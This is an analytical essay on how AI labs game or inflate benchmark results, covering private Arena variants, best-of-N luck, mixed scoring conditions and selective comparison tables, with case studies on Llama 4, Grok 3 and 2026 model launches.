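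It explains the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues less well. Newer models were better at answering in a particular format, and giving older models practice material removed the difference. Someone had presumably chosen similar material for the newer models. The choice may have had an innocent purpose, because customers also ask multiple-choice and math questions, or it may have been a response to scores alone, with no thought of competitors.

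Specialization can also look like gaming. Anthropic's strength in software and OpenAI's in math may reflect what their customers pay for, or what their researchers do best. New tests in the same subject can help distinguish specialization from gaming. If OpenAI's lead in math persists on problems that no lab has seen, the skill is real, even if OpenAI developed it to compete on math leaderboards.

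A better way to test the role of rank would be to track results on a benchmark after it loses its importance. When labs stop advertising their SWE-bench Verified scores, first place matters less, but the old problems remain on the web. If contamination was accidental, new models should still have memorized them. If labs trained for the benchmark to beat one another, the part of their advantage that came from deliberate training should shrink in later models, and similar training should begin for SWE-bench Pro or whichever test customers watch next.

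## Risk-taking, private variants and keeping the best score

Training for a test raises a lab's expected score. A lab can also choose how much its actual score might differ from that expectation. Suppose Alder could retrain last year's model on more data and score about 81% on Ledger, give or take a few points. Or it could try an unproven design that would also average 81% but might easily score 71% or 91%. Investors who pay by the point would pay the same for either, on average, but if they pay only for first place, Alder may have good reason to prefer one over the other.

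### When labs choose their own risk

In Lazear and Rosen's model, a larger prize gap makes contestants work harder. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets contestants choose the spread of their results as well as their effort. Hvide found that if they can take unlimited risk at no cost, they take infinite risk and make no effort.

The proof is simplest if Alder and Birch first choose their spreads, σ_A and σ_B, then see each other's choice and decide how much effort to make. If luck follows a bell curve, Alder's chance of winning is

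$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

After the labs have chosen their projects, each puts in effort to add points until the marginal cost equals the value of one more point, which is (W₁ − W₂)/(s√(2π)) when the labs are level. The projects' risk affects that value only through the combined spread s, so the value is the same for both labs even if Alder's project is much riskier than Birch's. If there is enough noise for the labs to settle on definite amounts of effort, they make the same effort and each wins half the time.

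A lab's chance of winning will be 50% whatever spread it chooses. But more spread makes each point less valuable, so both labs will put in less effort later. Each lab therefore wants more spread, whatever the other has chosen. If risk is free and unlimited, s grows without end, the value of a point falls to zero, and effort falls with it. If risk is limited, both labs choose the maximum.

In the earlier example with a $60 million prize gap, each lab had 5 points of noise and spent $17 million. If Alder alone raised its noise to 10 points, an extra point would be worth $2.1 million instead of $3.4 million, so each lab would spend only $6.9 million. Each lab would still win half the time and would be $10 million better off.

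The result for limited risk depends on the labs seeing each other's choices. If they choose risk and effort in secret, it is not an equilibrium for both to take the maximum risk. Alder could do better by taking a little less risk and working a little harder, because each extra point would then raise its chance of winning by more. When risk is unlimited, both labs taking infinite risk is still an equilibrium, because nothing Alder does changes its chance of winning against a rival whose score is completely random.

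AI labs look more like Lazear and Rosen's contestants than like Hvide's. According to *SOTA or Luck?*, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Small, frequent gains suggest steady work, although a list of records leaves out every gamble that failed. Risk-taking also has drawbacks and limits for a lab. A failed training run wastes computing time, customers may leave if a new model turns out badly, and no score can exceed 100%.

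### Leaders play safe and followers gamble

Hvide's contestants start level. Bronars (1987), in an unpublished paper called *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, argued that a contestant who is ahead will play safe and one who is behind will gamble. This follows from the formula above, because more spread moves both labs' chances toward 50%, which helps the lab that is behind and hurts the one in front.

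Suppose Birch expects to finish 5 points behind Alder, and each lab's score has 5 points of noise. Birch wins 24% of the time. If it switches to a project with the same average but 15 points of noise, it wins 38% of the time. Alder would rather reduce its own noise, because cutting it to 2 points while Birch's stays at 5 would raise Alder's chance of winning from 76% to 82%.

Economists have looked for this behavior among mutual funds, whose managers compete for places in annual rankings that investors use. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds behind at midyear increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how much new money different returns attracted to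 work out when a fund would gain by taking more risk. They compared funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that managers had adjusted their risk in the predicted direction.

In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the first kind of test with daily returns, and the pattern disappeared. The monthly returns that Brown and colleagues used had given biased estimates of volatility. This objection applies less to Chevalier and Ellison, who examined the funds' holdings. In *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that trailing managers took less risk when they were more likely to lose their jobs. This suggests that trailing contestants take big risks only when a bad result wouldn't do them serious harm.

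A lab that tests private variants has much less to lose from taking risks because it can keep a bad score to itself, whereas a mutual fund has to publish a bad year's return.

### The expected best of many tries

Suppose Alder enters N variants on Arena that are all equally good, and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating equals the true value μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The best rating is below x only if all N are, so if each rating is below x with probability F(x), the best one is below x with probability F(x)ᴺ. For bell-curve noise, the average of the best rating is

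$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma e_N, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles leave a standard error of about 6.3 rating points, which gives these results:

| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true value | Expected excess on Arena, in rating points |
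|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

They use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), which is an upper bound on the expected excess. For 27 variants it gives 2.57 standard deviations, more than a quarter too high.

If two models are equally good, an excess of 12.7 points for one would make it appear to win 52% of their battles. That small difference can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Most of the excess comes from the first ten variants.

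The best of 27 ratings also varies only about half as much as a single rating. Keeping the best score therefore carries little risk, because it raises the expected result and makes it more predictable. Bronars's leader should want to do it as much as the follower does. A lab with no rivals should want to do it too if its investors pay more for a higher score, so private testing alone is not evidence of competition for rank.

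If Alder and Birch both test 27 variants, both published ratings rise by about 13 points and neither lab gains on the other. But their variants still use up votes. Arena shows new models more often, so many private variants can leave public models with fewer battles, as Singh and colleagues point out. The public ratings then become noisier.

On a fixed test, variants do not have independent luck, because they all answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is only

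$$\sigma e_N\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With Ledger's 2 points of noise, keeping the best of 27 variants raises the score by an average of 4 points if the variants' scores are independent and 1.3 points if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.9.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows how hard it is to choose the right ρ. Yang and Chen measured it in five variants of a small Qwen model on two tests, MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled together, but only 0.46 when they averaged each variant's two test scores, as a leaderboard might. Averaging gives GSM8K's 1,319 questions as much weight as MMLU's 14,042, so GSM8K produced about 91% of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed less on GSM8K. The correlation between the averages rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its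 individual questions, as the random sample. In most of their scenarios, 27 related variants offer much less opportunity for luck than 27 unrelated ones, and they calculate that the related variants call for the same statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent tries.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a lab tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many hidden tries a published lead could withstand. They applied this to 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to support a claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even if the lab had tried only one variant. Hidden testing could therefore change the conclusion for only the other three pairs, and in one of those the claim would fail if the lab had secretly tried as few as three variants.

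Luck inflates the top score even when every lab enters just one model, because the model that ranks first among many was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this effect by ranking the models again on smaller random sets of tasks and measuring how far each winner's score on its set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and the method attributes 0.9 points of that to luck. Seven of the 13 record-breaking gains in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

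### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues provide the main evidence that labs used private testing on a large scale. They combined data from several sources, covering about 2 million Arena battles, 243 models and 42 organizations. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than rival models, and learned about private testing when they asked Arena's operators why.

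Arena's public data left out private variants. To find them, the researchers ran 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the ratings. The models' answers are not always reliable. Some variants said they were ChatGPT, but the researchers attribute them to LMArena's own research on routing requests between models.

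Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. The researchers found none from academic labs and could not identify the makers of 14 other variants.

The paper estimates the benefit by simulating families of variants with an average rating of 1,200. Testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, and a weaker family that could choose its best variant overtook a stronger one with a single entry. One summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, which does not match the main text.

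A 50-point gain from keeping the best of 20 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so the variants in the simulation must really differ in how much voters like them.

They also ran two tests on the actual site. The first used the pair of identical models mentioned earlier, whose ratings differed by 17 points. In the second, they entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to noise than the 17-point one, although the uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases.

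Labs also differed in how much they could learn from Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. There were several reasons for this:

- On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled. The highest figure for the nonprofit lab Allen AI was 3.4%.
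- A lab that ran its own model for Arena saw every prompt users sent to it. If another company hosted the model, the lab could request only 20% of the data.
- Each private variant brought in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.
- Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to disappear in this way.

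Old prompts can help a lab prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To find out how much this data was worth, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. The total amount of training was the same, but Arena conversations made up none of the material for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users:

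| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. The data helped with Arena-style prompts, but MMLU is a weak check on whether it helped with anything else, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without getting better at a multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge. Testing on new conversations from outside Arena would have been a better check.

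The researchers also simulated the effect of retiring a model. They gradually changed the type of prompt given to four models and removed one model halfway through. The other three ended up in a different order than when all four had stayed. Arena rates models on the assumption that their old battles are still a good guide to their strength, which stops being true if users begin asking for different things.

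### How Arena's operators answered

The operators first responded on social media, stressing that they published a score only for the model a lab released. Willison objected that this avoided the main issue, which was that a lab could test dozens of models and withdraw all but the best.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gave a fuller answer and disputed six claims.

LMArena disputed Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and gave 40.9% from its own statistics. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues put models with published weights but restricted use in a separate group, and their estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

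The operators said that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary choice of spread and had nothing to do with Arena. They put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink toward zero as new users voted. Their estimate is close to the 14 points shown for equally good variants in the table above.

**Identical models with different ratings.** The researchers entered the same model twice to show that noise alone could move it several places in the ranking. LMArena said the two ratings were within the expected noise. It is right that they don't show a difference in quality, but their overlapping ranges are consistent with the researchers' point.

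**Preferential treatment.** According to LMArena, any lab could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and large labs tested more because they built more. LMArena said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI or xAI. A comparison with Meta would have supported LMArena's case less, since Singh and colleagues counted 43 Meta variants. Cohere also started testing privately only after it learned of the practice while asking about something else.

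In March 2024, LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models. In its reply, it promised that a future version would explicitly allow every lab to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules did not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes this permission.

LMArena correctly pointed out that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by an AI. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match, found across many ordinary models, may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

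The largest remaining dispute is about variants whose true ratings differ. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a lab tests 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes each. The winner's published rating would average about 47 points above that of a typical variant. About 43 of those points are a real advantage with voters, because true differences account for about 91% of the variation in ratings. The other 4 are luck and would disappear with new votes.

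The chosen variant is the one voters like most, but voters also reward things like length and a friendly tone. Singh and colleagues therefore go a little too far in counting the whole 43-point gain as bias, as does LMArena in saying that any substantial gain must come from a better model. The part of the gain that comes from pleasing voters without doing better work is gaming, and its size can't be measured by collecting more votes. Outsiders also can't tell how much Meta's 27 variants differed, because nobody has published their ratings.

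Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes with the labs it criticized, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

Arena did change its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that a lab tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. In its reply, Arena had promised this label only for labs that tested more than ten variants at once. Arena still allows private testing and gives labs conversation data from it.

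New votes remove the luck completely only if Arena leaves the old votes out of the rating, as Hays and colleagues also mention. If Arena combined 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the lucky excess would remain. A lab may also get most of its publicity in the first days, while the score is still preliminary.

### Entering near-copies in public

A lab can benefit from luck even if it hides nothing. Hays and colleagues studied "strategic candidacy", in which a lab publicly enters several copies or near-copies of one model and cares only about the one that ranks highest.

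Each copy of a model gets its own votes, so entering more copies gives a lab more chances at a lucky score. If ten labs have equally good models and enter one each, each lab has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

Adding a copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which could help or hurt Alder's original entry. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are enough models and votes. An extra copy then benefits the lab if the model has some chance of winning a contest the lab cares about and the lab isn't already certain to win it. Their proof assumes that votes follow Arena's statistical model exactly, so the problem does not come from careless or dishonest voting.

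They then ran simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026, treating the published ratings as the models' true quality. One extra copy moved some models up by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories such as coding and expert questions, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes.

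Copies did little for the very best and very worst models. A model already in the top three can rise by two places at most, and ratings are further apart at both ends of the table. The models that gained most were in crowded parts of the ranking, where a few points gained by luck can move a model past many others. A rise from 40th place to 32nd may be worth very little in itself, but it could matter more if the model is also competing for first place among, say, cheap or open-weight models. Hays and colleagues propose a ranking rule that would remove most of the advantage of entering copies.

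### Did trailing labs test more variants?

If labs behaved like Bronars's contestants, those behind would take more risks than those ahead. Singh and colleagues' counts allow a rough test of this. The researchers mention three labs that had recently reached first place on Arena: Google and OpenAI in November 2024, and OpenAI and xAI in March 2025. The table below leaves out Cohere, whose variants were part of the study, and LMArena's own models.

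| Lab | Private variants on the main leaderboard, January–March 2025 | Recently in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | No |
| Google | 10 | Yes |
| Amazon | 7 | No |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 2 | No |
| xAI | 1 | Yes |
| Alibaba, Reka and StepFun | 1 each | No |
| Nine others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek | 0 | No |

The three recent leaders tested an average of 4.3 variants each, and the other 15 labs averaged 2.6. Without Meta, the average for the other labs falls to 0.9. The researchers found no variants from most of the labs behind the leaders, although Meta fits the idea of a trailing lab that tests many variants.

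Three months of data from 18 labs can't settle the question. The 14 unidentified variants could change the averages, and Meta was about to release a major model while some other labs were not. Some labs may not have known they could test several variants, and a lab also needs enough money and staff to produce them.

The leading labs also appear to have tested several variants. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on November 20, and regained it the next day with a different version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that a lab could do this without testing several versions at once.

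Leading labs have as much reason as any other lab to test variants privately and publish only the best score. Bronars's prediction that leaders take fewer risks applies when a lab has to accept the result of a gamble, good or bad, but private testing lets a lab discard the bad results.

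## What labs choose to report

A lab can also discard a bad result after testing by leaving it out of the comparison table it publishes with a new model. These tables usually have a row for each benchmark and columns for the new model and a few older and rival models. The lab decides what goes in every column, including those for rival models.

### Choices behind a comparison table

A lab can make an ordinary model look like the best one just by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have equally good models, and each model has an even chance of leading on any of ten benchmarks. If the results are independent, Alder's model will lead on at least three benchmarks about 95% of the time, and Alder could publish a table of just those three. Real results are correlated, so a much weaker model might not lead on any benchmark.

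Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model, gives two results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

Labs also use majority votes. With "cons@64", short for consensus at 64, the model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. Suppose Alder's model is always right on 67% of Ledger's problems, right in 70% of attempts on another 20%, and always wrong on the remaining 13%. Birch's model has the same pattern, but its shares are 68%, 20% and 12%. On a single attempt, Alder averages 67 + 0.7 × 20 = 81% and Birch averages 82%. On a problem that a model gets right 70% of the time, the chance that more than half of 64 attempts are right is

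$$\sum_{k=33}^{64}\binom{64}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{64-k} > 0.999$$

so voting turns nearly all of these problems into correct answers:

| Scoring method | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81% | 82% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 87% | 88% |

Birch leads by a point under either method. But if Alder publishes its 87% with voting next to Birch's 82% without it, Alder appears to lead by five points, even though both numbers are accurate. Voting also takes 64 times as much computing, which few customers would pay for.

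Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for that model on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the "xhigh" setting, at $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at the maximum setting, at $44.70 per task. A lab that runs every setting and reports the best score may benefit from some luck, as it does when it picks the best of several private variants.

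A lab may also have several versions of a model. If one version scores 85% on Ledger and 70% on a writing test, and another scores 78% and 80%, a table that lists the model's scores as 85% and 80% gives a pair of results that neither version achieved.

Finally, the lab needs figures for its rivals. It can run their models itself, copy the scores they published, or use a public leaderboard. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it used the best result it could find for each rival, whether reported by the rival or by someone else. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) reports that rivals had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks in xAI's table.

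### Llama 4

Meta's launch of Llama 4 is the best-known case of a lab reporting the score of a flattering version of its model. In early April 2025, Meta released two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta said in its announcement, which Willison reproduced, that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reported that this score put that version in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

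A close reader of the announcement could see that the score belonged to an experimental version, but it was harder to tell that this was not the model people could download, or that Meta had tuned it for voters. Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch.

Users soon noticed that the Maverick they had downloaded seemed worse than the experimental version on LMArena. That version fell from second place to fifth with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Some people accused Meta of training on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software to the new models.

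LMArena responded on April 8 by releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

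By April 12, Meta's plain Maverick model ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for months (*Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, 2025).

The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The released Maverick did better on fixed tests, though still not well enough to place second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking when it was released. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its Intelligence Index, one behind GPT-4o and four behind DeepSeek's V3.

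As he prepared to leave Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told Heikkilä that the "results were fudged a little bit" (*Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Financial Times, January 2026). In Heikkilä's paraphrase, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Al-Dahle had denied training on test sets but had not denied using several versions, so LeCun's account does not contradict his.

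LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset afterwards, lost confidence in everyone involved, and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group that built Llama. Many people left, and LeCun expected more to follow. In June 2025, Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab to build Meta's most advanced models. The interview does not establish how much of this was due to the benchmarks. Llama 4 was also a commercial disappointment, which could have led to a reorganization without any scandal.

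LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said he had been involved in almost none of Meta's language model work since the first Llama. He thought such models were a dead end and was starting a company to pursue a different approach, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But his statement fits what was already public about the LMArena entry.

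One of LeCun's complaints fits tournament theory less well. He said Zuckerberg had pressed the group to work faster, and that it responded by choosing ideas that were "essentially safe and proved". In Bronars's model, a contestant who is behind gambles, but the group behaved more like Kempf and colleagues' trailing fund managers, who took fewer risks when their jobs were in danger. Entering a customized model on LMArena may have looked like the safer way to catch up.

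### Grok 3

Two months before the Llama 4 launch, xAI and OpenAI argued publicly over the number of attempts behind a benchmark score. xAI had published a graph of scores on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam. Two versions of its new Grok 3 model appeared to beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model at the time. According to a TechCrunch article reposted by Kowatek, OpenAI employees objected that the graph left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64, which uses 64 attempts at each problem.

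Their objection mattered to the ranking. xAI was advertising Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI", but on a first attempt, both versions scored lower than o3-mini-high, and the larger one was also slightly behind OpenAI's older o1 at medium effort.

Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own. But those charts mostly compared OpenAI's models with each other. They could exaggerate an upgrade, but they didn't put OpenAI ahead of another company. An independent researcher then drew a chart showing nearly every model's score at cons@64.

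xAI did not need to invent a number or train on a test to claim first place. It only had to compare two models under different conditions, as Alder did in the example. Understating a rival's score on purpose would go further and amount to sabotage, but nothing in the dispute shows that xAI intended this.

### Launch posts in autumn 2026

OpenAI's September post for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results. In 13 of them, OpenAI gives no score for any other company's model. Astra leads in 21 of the other 27, ties for first in one, and trails in five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight.

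OpenAI reported Astra's score of 67.0 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index but gave no figure for Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fable 5.1 led the index with 70. Artificial Analysis may have published that score too late for OpenAI to use it. OpenAI also included two other Claude models that narrowly beat Astra.

OpenAI also disclosed a worse result. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in the first sentence of the post, but further down it lists Astra fourth of six on the Intelligence Index, behind three Claude models. A reader who stops at the first sentence would get the wrong idea of Astra's rank on that index.

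Anthropic's table of benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, has 15 lines. Fable or Mythos leads on 13 of them, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher on a test of business automation, 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 leads on one of the two measures of knowledge work. Several lines have no score for Carbon, which Google had announced less than two weeks earlier and had released to only a few users.

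Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Only vetted users can get Mythos, which achieved the leading scores in cybersecurity and protein design. Most customers therefore can't buy the version that produced some of the 13 wins.

Anthropic seems to have left at least one weaker result out of the launch table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 also beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, in which a judge evaluates finished work. Franzen lists two losses, neither on that test, so the result probably appears only in Fable 5.2's much longer technical document. Opus 5.5 is also an Anthropic model, so this omission did not hide a rival's win.

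OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra second overall on the index, behind Fable 5.2. Both results can be right because the index combines many tests.

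The labs often used different conditions for their own models and their rivals':

| Comparison | Publisher's own model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (OpenAI, September) | OpenAI's own test software | Claude Opus 5, with no software specified |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (OpenAI, September) | Extra instructions on writing clean code | No extra instructions mentioned |
| BenchCAD (OpenAI, September) | No changes to the test mentioned | Claude models, with three changes to the test |
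| FrontierCode 2.0 (Anthropic, November) | Fable 5.2 at Xhigh effort | Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium effort |
| CyScenarioBench (Anthropic, November) | Mythos 5.2 on one set of tasks | GPT-6 Cyber on different tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI, November) | No omissions mentioned | Fable 5.2, with nine tasks left out |

The labs disclosed most of these differences in footnotes or technical documents, and not all of the differences favor the publisher. A fallback model had completed the nine missing tasks in place of Fable 5.2, and leaving them out could have raised or lowered Fable 5.2's score. In September, OpenAI had handled a similar problem differently on a health benchmark, using an answer from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused a question.

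The largest known effect of a difference in test setup is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to discover. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, gives scores for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its table, with a footnote about the harness.

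According to ARC Prize, the two scores measure different things. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A customer who will have those features might reasonably care more about the 99.9%, but it is a poor comparison with a rival's score unless the rival also used its own best software. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

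### When silence is bad news

In 1981, Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that this kind of selection should fail. They showed that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of low quality, and that sellers will therefore reveal almost everything.

Suppose four labs have tested their models on Ledger and scored 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Customers know that these are the four scores but not which lab got which. If no lab published its score, customers would assume 75% for each. The labs with 90% and 80% would do better to publish. Once they did, customers would assume 65% for the other two, so the lab with 70% would publish as well. Customers could then work out that the remaining lab scored 60%.

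Labs have a reason to publish even weak scores if customers take a missing score as a sign of a bad one. This works only if labs can't lie about their scores and publishing costs little. Customers must also know that every lab has a score, and think about why one is missing.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined what happens when buyers aren't sure that the seller has any information. Let q be the chance that a lab has run the test, and suppose that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A lab with a low score can now pass for one that never ran the test. It will stay silent if its score is below a threshold t, at which publishing and silence leave customers with the same impression:

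$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If the share of labs that have run the test, q, is 75%, the threshold t is about 33. A quarter of all labs then have no score to publish, and their models would average 50 if tested. Another quarter have run the test but withhold their scores, which average about 17. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a score of 33 for both. If q rises to 96%, the threshold falls to about 17. If every lab is known to have run the test, the threshold falls to zero and every lab publishes its score.

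This suggests that labs will be more open about well-known tests that outsiders also run. OpenAI's September table fits this prediction. All five rows that Astra lost come from outside benchmarks, such as the Intelligence Index, where customers could look up the scores anyway. Astra came first in all nine rows from tests that OpenAI describes as internal. If Astra did badly on other internal tests, customers wouldn't know to ask about them. But a company tends to build internal tests for the skills it has been working on, so Astra might have led on all nine without any selective reporting.

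Hidden settings are harder to detect than missing rows. To notice the omission in xAI's graph, a reader had to know that cons@64 existed and that o3-mini-high had a score on it. OpenAI's employees knew both and had good reason to point out the omission. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between informed parties can bring out the truth even when the audience is not very sophisticated. Rivals may give a lab more reason to publish a slanted comparison, but they also make exposure more likely.

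### Would labs do this without rivals?

A company with no competitors would still want to advertise its best results. The 13 rows in which OpenAI compares Astra only with its own models, or with nothing, can help it sell upgrades to existing customers. A higher score might also attract customers who would otherwise buy nothing, so a monopolist could pick the most flattering effort setting or, as Meta did, use a different version for each benchmark.

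The Grok 3 graph is harder to explain without a rival, since Grok 3's advantage came from scoring the two companies' models differently. If xAI had cared only about its own score, it could have published the cons@64 result and left out o3-mini-high. But comparative advertising is common in other industries too, and a company may use it to win a few customers from a competitor even if ranking first brings no special benefit.

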